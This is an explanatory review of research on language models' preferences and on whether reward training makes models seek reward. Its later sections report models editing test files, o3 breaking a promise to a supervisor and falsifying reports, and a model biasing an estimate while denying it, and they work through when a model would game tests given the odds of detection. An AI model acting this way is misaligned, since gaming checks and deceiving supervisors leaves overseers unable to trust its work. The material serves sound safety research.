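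The models fit expected utility theory better as they become more capable, as someone who thinks that one simple theory covers all intelligence would predict. The larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping data. If so, the resemblance is little evidence about intelligence in general.

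### Reasoning before answering

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on all four axioms. Models that reasoned step by step before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, regardless of family or size. Without this reasoning, models often failed even basic requirements.

Reasoning also pushed the models towards choosing whichever option was worth more on average. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, a model that reasons can work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Tak and colleagues studied closely, switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. It gave probabilities almost their actual weight and showed little aversion to losses, so prospect theory's main departures from expected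 utility were nearly absent. But it avoided bets with unknown odds, as most people do in Ellsberg's problem.

The axioms don't require an agent to maximise expected money, and Bernoulli's pauper would be foolish to do so. A prompt could also completely change the model's attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel even mild fear, the models never gambled. Adding a fear signal to Qwen3-4B's internal activations had a more gradual effect. Both methods reduced the model's consistency only modestly, so a few words can give a model very different preferences that are almost as coherent as the original ones.

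### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and most ranked investments with almost perfect transitivity. They did much worse on two other tests, in which a score of 1 is perfect:

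| Model | Transitivity | Ignores a bad third option | Treats identical options alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

The middle test adds an investment that is worse than both of the others and checks whether the odds of choosing one of the originals over the other stay the same. This is the constant-ratio rule that Shafir's honeybees and jays broke, and it differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the bad option changing those odds by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%. The models' rankings were more stable than the odds, so the effect matters mainly when two investments are almost equally attractive.

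The last column reflects a preference for a position on the list. When both investments were identical, most models nearly always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But position can matter when the options are similar rather than identical. Buchanan and Foster removed its effect from the transitivity scores by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, but a user who asks only once may still get an answer affected by position.

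All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. We can use the fitted preferences to predict how two of them would choose between an average return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and an average return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Qwen3 (8B) should take the higher return and Ministral 3 the lower risk. Both choices are consistent with expected utility theory, so an investor can't use the theory to choose between the models.

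The high transitivity scores seem to conflict with Tak and colleagues' poor results for models that don't reason. The investments differed in only two numbers, so a simple formula is enough to rank them consistently. Buchanan and Foster's test of completeness was also undemanding, because a model passed if it answered with one of the permitted letters.

### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

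Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave models harder comparisons. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, read pairs of short stories about different kinds of wrongdoing, such as disloyalty and the violation of something sacred, and chose the worse one. Each model judged six sets of stories, from more to less severe, in two presentation orders. This produced 60 sets of choices, and Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each:

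| What the choices must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which it follows at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings, with each answer drawn from one of them | 13 of 60 |

The mixture test is stricter than checking whether a model's majority choices are transitive. Suppose a model judges an injury worse than a betrayal 90% of the time, and a betrayal worse than a desecration 90% of the time. If each answer comes from some consistent ranking, at least 80% of the rankings must agree with both judgments, so the model should judge the injury worse than the desecration at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its majority choices are still transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce these percentages.

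Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases, although order should make no moral difference. In one of Grok's sets, the kind of wrongdoing ranked worst became the second least bad after the reversal.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models suddenly appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, and nearly the same one. An invented example shows how averaging can do this:

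| Judgment | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury worse than betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal worse than desecration | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Injury worse than desecration | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, most answers ranked injury above betrayal, betrayal above desecration, and desecration above injury. In the reversed order, most answers formed the opposite cycle. Averaging the two orders gives a consistent ranking, but the model's answers did not fit that ranking in either order.

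Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over presentation order. This is sensible if order only adds a fixed bias towards "A", because the bias cancels out. But their low rate of circular preferences therefore describes the average of many answers, and a model's individual answers may be less consistent. Wasson and colleagues tested models without step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning might make moral choices more stable too.

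### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences that fit a utility function also motivate a model. They first asked seven models to choose which people to save, based on religion or nationality, which animals to save, and which political policies they preferred. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. Most of the preferences were sensible. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, mentions that the models would rather save elephants than cockroaches. But the models valued the lives of atheists and Muslims well above those of Christians.

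Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese texts into English. They told the models that each piece was a competition entry, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for one near the bottom. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without knowing about the outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance.

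Other changes to the prompt had clear effects on the same tasks:

| The prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | An outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Appeals for extra effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred outcome did so in none. The appeal also made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while the offer added fewer than two words.

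Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations. The models could have written better, since they did so in response to the appeal for effort. Preferred outcomes didn't improve the essays more when the gap in utility was larger, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 people than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference.

The models did worse work when the sponsor's cause was harmful, even though that sponsor was just as fictional as the others. This is some evidence against the explanation that a model doesn't try harder because it treats the sponsor as fictional. But the worse work may be a trained reaction to harmful wording, in which case it doesn't show that the models treated the story as real. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the strongest models available.

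### Advice, estimates and games

Language models' preferences carry over to some of their other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients, then asked the models in separate conversations for advice on where a user should donate. The models' advice ranked the recipients in almost the same order as their preferences did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

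Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one did slightly worse and two showed no effect. Preferences made no detectable difference on longer tasks involving tools, but that experiment was too small to detect a slight effect. An effect on donation advice is less surprising than an effect on work would be, because recommending a donation is very similar to stating a preference. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences during tasks. They also think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data rather than the deliberate pursuit of goals.

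Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' values affect answers that are supposed to be impartial. In one test, a user asked how many spots the world's giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. In another test, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI.

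The giraffe estimate decides where the money goes, so it works much like a choice between outcomes, whereas writing a better essay only improves the chance of winning a prize. This difference may explain why values affected the estimates but not the essays. However, Betley and colleagues report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If this result holds up, preferences can sometimes motivate work too.

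Games offer another way to test whether stated preferences predict choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict what they would do in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were often wrong, most consistently about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

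Researchers can instead infer a model's preferences from the decisions they care about. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would do, then find the utilities that best explain its decisions. For example, if a model recommends treating a patient whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, its choices imply that failing to treat a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. A hospital could then check whether its doctors agree.

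### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to train models as well as to test them. A developer could generate artificial choices, record the model's answers and calculate how far those answers depart from a theorem's conditions. Training would then penalise larger departures. Nobody would need to label any answer as correct, because the calculation uses only the model's answers.

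For beliefs, the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each pound staked against the model. If a model is 61% confident that a claim is true and 40% confident that it is false, the bettor can make half a penny per pound whatever happens. For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI, so the shopper whose two purchases scored 0.8 has a penalty of 0.2. A third penalty covers choices that depend on both beliefs and utilities.

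The penalty on beliefs may be useful. Andrews cites work by Paleka and colleagues (2025) in which more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The benefit of the penalty on preferences is less clear, because a shopping assistant that spent every budget entirely on chocolate would incur no penalty, even if its users disliked chocolate. Andrews therefore recommends the penalties only alongside other kinds of training.

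Two of the experiments illustrate that consistency does little to constrain a model's aims. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow two utility functions, one almost risk-neutral and the other clearly risk-averse, and the copies' choices closely matched their targets. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and making those preferences more consistent would not improve them.

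Training on the penalties would also make a good score harder to interpret. A model that has practised thousands of budget problems may be consistent only on problems of that kind, so the developer would need to test it on other kinds.

### Wording, roles and textbook answers

It is hard to tell how much of a model's consistency comes from the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and inserted long extracts of software code. GPT-4o's utilities barely changed. Yet in the moral comparisons, reversing the order of the options often changed the ranking. The difference may be partly due to the options themselves. Changes in presentation are less likely to alter a ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000 than a ranking of similar wrongs.

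Changes to the context can matter more. In a Federal Reserve paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) report that most models split money equally in games where they could keep it, but moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt hid the social setting. Giving the models a persona had a smaller effect. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites other studies in which personas changed models' preferences substantially. Andrews mentions that Wen (2025) found models' choices less consistent, with more violations of revealed-preference tests, when they played roles such as economist or biotechnology expert.

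Models are also trained on a great deal of text about rational choice. When a model multiplies 10% by $100 and takes the gamble, it may be solving a familiar exercise. This doesn't affect whether its choices are economically rational, but it does affect whether the pattern will continue in unfamiliar situations. A model could likewise learn from human writing to answer that elephants matter more than cockroaches, without that answer influencing anything else it does.

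One remedy is to test models on choices that no textbook covers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests ChatGPT and Qwen with two invented currencies. The models are told that the currencies have equal value but that people treat them differently. Slama and colleagues cite Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), who used trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most models had no unified set of preferences. This suggests that models copy some of their consistency in more ordinary choices from people.

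### Model, persona or conversation

A chatbot might recommend bonds over shares to a pensioner and shares over bonds to a 25-year-old. These recommendations are inconsistent if they express one agent's preferences between bonds and shares, but both may be right if the chatbot is acting for each client in turn. Whether a model satisfies the axioms therefore depends on which of its answers we attribute to the same agent.

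One candidate for the agent is the trained model itself, including everything it could say under any prompt. This agent almost certainly has no single utility function. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and obtained a different set of utilities for each. Calling the model irrational for this would be as odd as calling an actor irrational for playing both Macbeth and Macduff.

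Another candidate is a persona, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present by default. Andrews recommends assigning a model one role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency only within that role. This is reasonable, but it could excuse too much inconsistency if we can posit a new persona whenever two answers conflict. Wasson and colleagues' results limit how much inconsistency personas can explain. If each answer came from one of several personas with consistent rankings, and the mixture of personas stayed the same throughout a set, the answers would pass the mixture test, but only 13 of the 60 sets did.

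A single conversation might also be the agent, since the model can refer back to what it has already said. Most of these experiments ask each question in a new conversation, which stops one answer from influencing the next. But this also prevents the model from following Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps, which requires an agent to remember which options it has turned down.

Which of these candidates we choose depends on what we want to know. A developer worried about misuse needs to know about every persona that a prompt could produce. Someone who lets a chatbot manage her savings mainly needs to know how one system, with its instructions and memory, behaves across all the conversations in which it handles her money. If it buys shares on Monday, sells them on Tuesday and pays a fee each time, she loses money even if its advice was consistent within each conversation.

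## Whether training by reward produces utility maximisers

If the chatbot that manages someone's savings wastes money on fees, a developer could use reinforcement learning to train it to stop. The chatbot makes trades, a program called the grader gives each month's trades a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more common. For a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

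The conclusion that the trained system maximises expected utility, with reward as its utility, combines three claims: that a reward can express what the developer wants, that training finds behaviour that earns a high reward, and that the trained system itself pursues reward. Any of them could be false even if the other two are true.

### Can a reward express any goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. It treats a goal as preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories.

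If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for each step as the utility that the step adds. If a history has a utility of 3 up to Monday and 5 up to Tuesday, Tuesday's reward is 2. But calculating this reward may require the whole history, and researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a first step, such as a commute, and let A and B be two ways the day could continue. The axiom requires that adding t at the start multiplies the strength of any preference between A and B by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. We can express this without mentioning utilities. If γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

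{½ (t, then A), ½ B} ~ {½ (t, then B), ½ A}.

Both give the commute half the time, and both give A and B equal chances, so the agent can't mind which of the two the commute delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every continuation h, with the agent preferring whatever has the higher expected u.

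Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a company wants a security robot to check a different door on each of two shifts, in either order. After checking one door, the robot should prefer the other. The first check therefore reverses a preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses examples like this one to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, and gives an efficient method for finding a reward when one exists. The company can fix the problem by making the reward also depend on which door the robot checked in the previous shift.

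Other goals break the original four axioms. Suppose a manager wants a courier robot to make as many deliveries as possible, with no more than one complaint a day on average:

| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 5 | 1 |
| Fast route | 9 | 2 |
| Coin toss between the careful route and staying in | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between the fast route and staying in | 4.5 | 1 |

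She prefers the careful route to the fast one, but prefers the coin toss that includes the fast route to the one that includes the careful route, which violates independence. Thornley's coffee-making robot violates completeness because it is designed to have a preferential gap between shutting down at noon and shutting down at six.

Bowling and colleagues don't think experiments on human irrationality count against their result, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This reply works when people make mistakes. It is less convincing for someone who understands the independence axiom and still wants to make Allais's choices, since the violation is then part of what she wants.

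Their theorem also covers a designer who sees things the agent doesn't. In that case the preferences are the designer's, and the theorem doesn't establish what the agent will come to want.

### Training doesn't always find the best-scoring behaviour

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that earned reward for satisfying artificial needs and could press a button that reset those needs with little penalty. They learned to press the button and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned the most reward. A computer search then adjusted twelve parameters to look for a better reward. The reward it selected gave no protection against this shortcut. Agents retrained on it, with a button they could press without penalty, did worse than agents rewarded only for the task.

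One reason training can miss the best behaviour is that it reinforces only what a system tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motivations as well as actions, since a way of thinking that never occurs can't be rewarded. Suppose a coding model cheats on one attempt in 1,000, and each round of training doubles the odds of cheating because cheating scores better. After 10 rounds it cheats about half the time, and after 20 almost always. If the model had never cheated, training could not have reinforced cheating.

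The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning with an equation from population genetics. The equation predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A related equation implies that the reward rises only while a model's attempts still differ in score.

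Like natural selection, training by reward can therefore remove some habits but not others. If a habit leaves a system open to a money pump but never reduces its reward in training, training doesn't select against it.

### Earning reward without wanting it

Hutter defined AIXI as a reward maximiser. A trained neural network is not defined that way, and in 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that it need not acquire reward as a goal. Training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions. These can consistently earn a high reward even if the system has no concept of reward, just as a bird can look for seed without any concept of fitness. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, rather than to collect the coin.

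The opposing argument starts with a system that understands it is being trained. Such a system can work out what the grader rewards and do that, which scores well in almost any environment, whereas running to the right works only in some. Training also cannot penalise this strategy when the grader rewards what the developers intended, because the system then behaves exactly as they want.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

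A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each training update increases the weight of whichever strategy earned the reward by 1%, and a developer can run at most 1,000 updates. Local habits, each useful in one environment, start with 1,000 times the weight of a general strategy of pleasing the grader.

| Training | Growth of each local habit | Growth of the general strategy | Final ratio, habit to general |
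|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 100 environments | 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 | 1 to 19 |

In the toy model too, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. But the calculation assumes that an update in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL*. Without this transfer, the general strategy also gets only 10 updates in each environment, and the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1.

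Like pleasing the grader, trying to do what the user wants is a general strategy that works almost everywhere, provided that graders reward it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Variety alone therefore explains why training might favour general motivations over narrow habits, but not which general motivation it favours. That probably depends on how often the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, such as code that passes its tests by cheating.

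### Changing o3's beliefs about its grader

A model motivated to please its grader behaves identically to one motivated to help its developers as long as the grader and developers agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these motives by giving models false beliefs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

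Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model version on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what people and graders like, not how an AI behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, to compare habits that start out rare with ones that start out common.

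The documents have to include both parties because, in early trials, models that learned one party's taste tended to attribute it to the others. Putting the beliefs in a prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote the code in the users' style.

The full experiment used three matters of coding style and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law), which required 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than early ones did, whichever party opposed it. Results for conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

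Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing a coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

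| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The method also picked out two models, supplied by Redwood Research, that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In one test of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 15 and 2. The method did less well with a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Changes during training are therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

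All the evidence of change over training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure extensively before it worked, and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

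A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval only to stop developers from changing it. The two may behave alike under supervision, but the second has no reason to please the grader once approval no longer affects whether developers change it.

### Measuring goals in systems that may be incoherent

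Højmark and colleagues take one possible goal, change the model's beliefs about how to achieve it, and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This method doesn't require the model to have a complete or transitive ranking. Its main limitation is that researchers have to think of the goal first, and the model might give more weight to another authority that they didn't include.

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness in general. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", but they tested this only in small grid worlds. Xu and Rivera use a classifier to compare optimal policies with random ones, and score each policy by the odds that it came from optimising a reward. If the classifier gives an 80% chance that it did, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Policies with high scores tended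 to pass through states that left more options open. This is a useful clue, because keeping options open helps with many goals, but a measure based on it would give a low score to a guard whose goal is to stay by a door.

Their classifier separates language models trained on one token in each text from those trained on every token. It placed models trained on ten tokens between the two groups, although its training data included no such models. The score can therefore vary by degree, as Levine thinks agency does, but it still reflects how a model was trained rather than what goals it has.

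Asking the model is easier but can mislead. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model's judgement of an action also may not stop the model from taking it. In one run of the promise test, the late version of o3 described its plan in its reasoning as explicit deception, then carried it out. Utility rankings fitted to models' stated choices also didn't predict how hard the models would work.

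### Predicting what a trained system will do

Suppose a coding model can try to fix a bug honestly, with a 60% chance of passing the tests, or edit the tests so that they pass. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, but a monitor notices edited tests with probability m, and the model then gets −1. Honest work has an expected reward of 0.6, and editing has (1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m. A model that maximises expected reward will therefore edit the tests if m is below 0.2. Two other models could have the same record up to now:

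| What the model has learned | Monitor notices 10% of edits | Monitor notices 30% of edits |
|---|---|---|
| To maximise expected reward | Edits the tests | Works honestly |
| To get the bug fixed | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| A habit of editing tests whenever it can | Edits the tests | Edits the tests |

(The first and third look alike if monitoring has always been weak, and the first and second if it has always been strong.)

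Expected-utility theory gives precise predictions for the first two models, but only once we know which outcomes each one values and what probability it assigns to the monitor noticing. We also need to know whether each model has the same goal elsewhere, since a model may take graders into account when it writes code but not when it chats. Calling the third model a utility maximiser predicts nothing, because we would have to infer its utilities from its habit.

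The late version of o3 is somewhere between these cases. If it cared only about reward and fully believed the documents, it would have broken its promise every time in one condition and never in the other. Its rates of 87% and 9% are much closer to this than the early version's 40% and 24%, but we can't tell from them whether it weighs rewards by their probabilities. Researchers could test this by teaching some copies that the grader notices one broken promise in ten and others that it notices three in ten, then checking whether their behaviour changes where the expected-reward calculation predicts.
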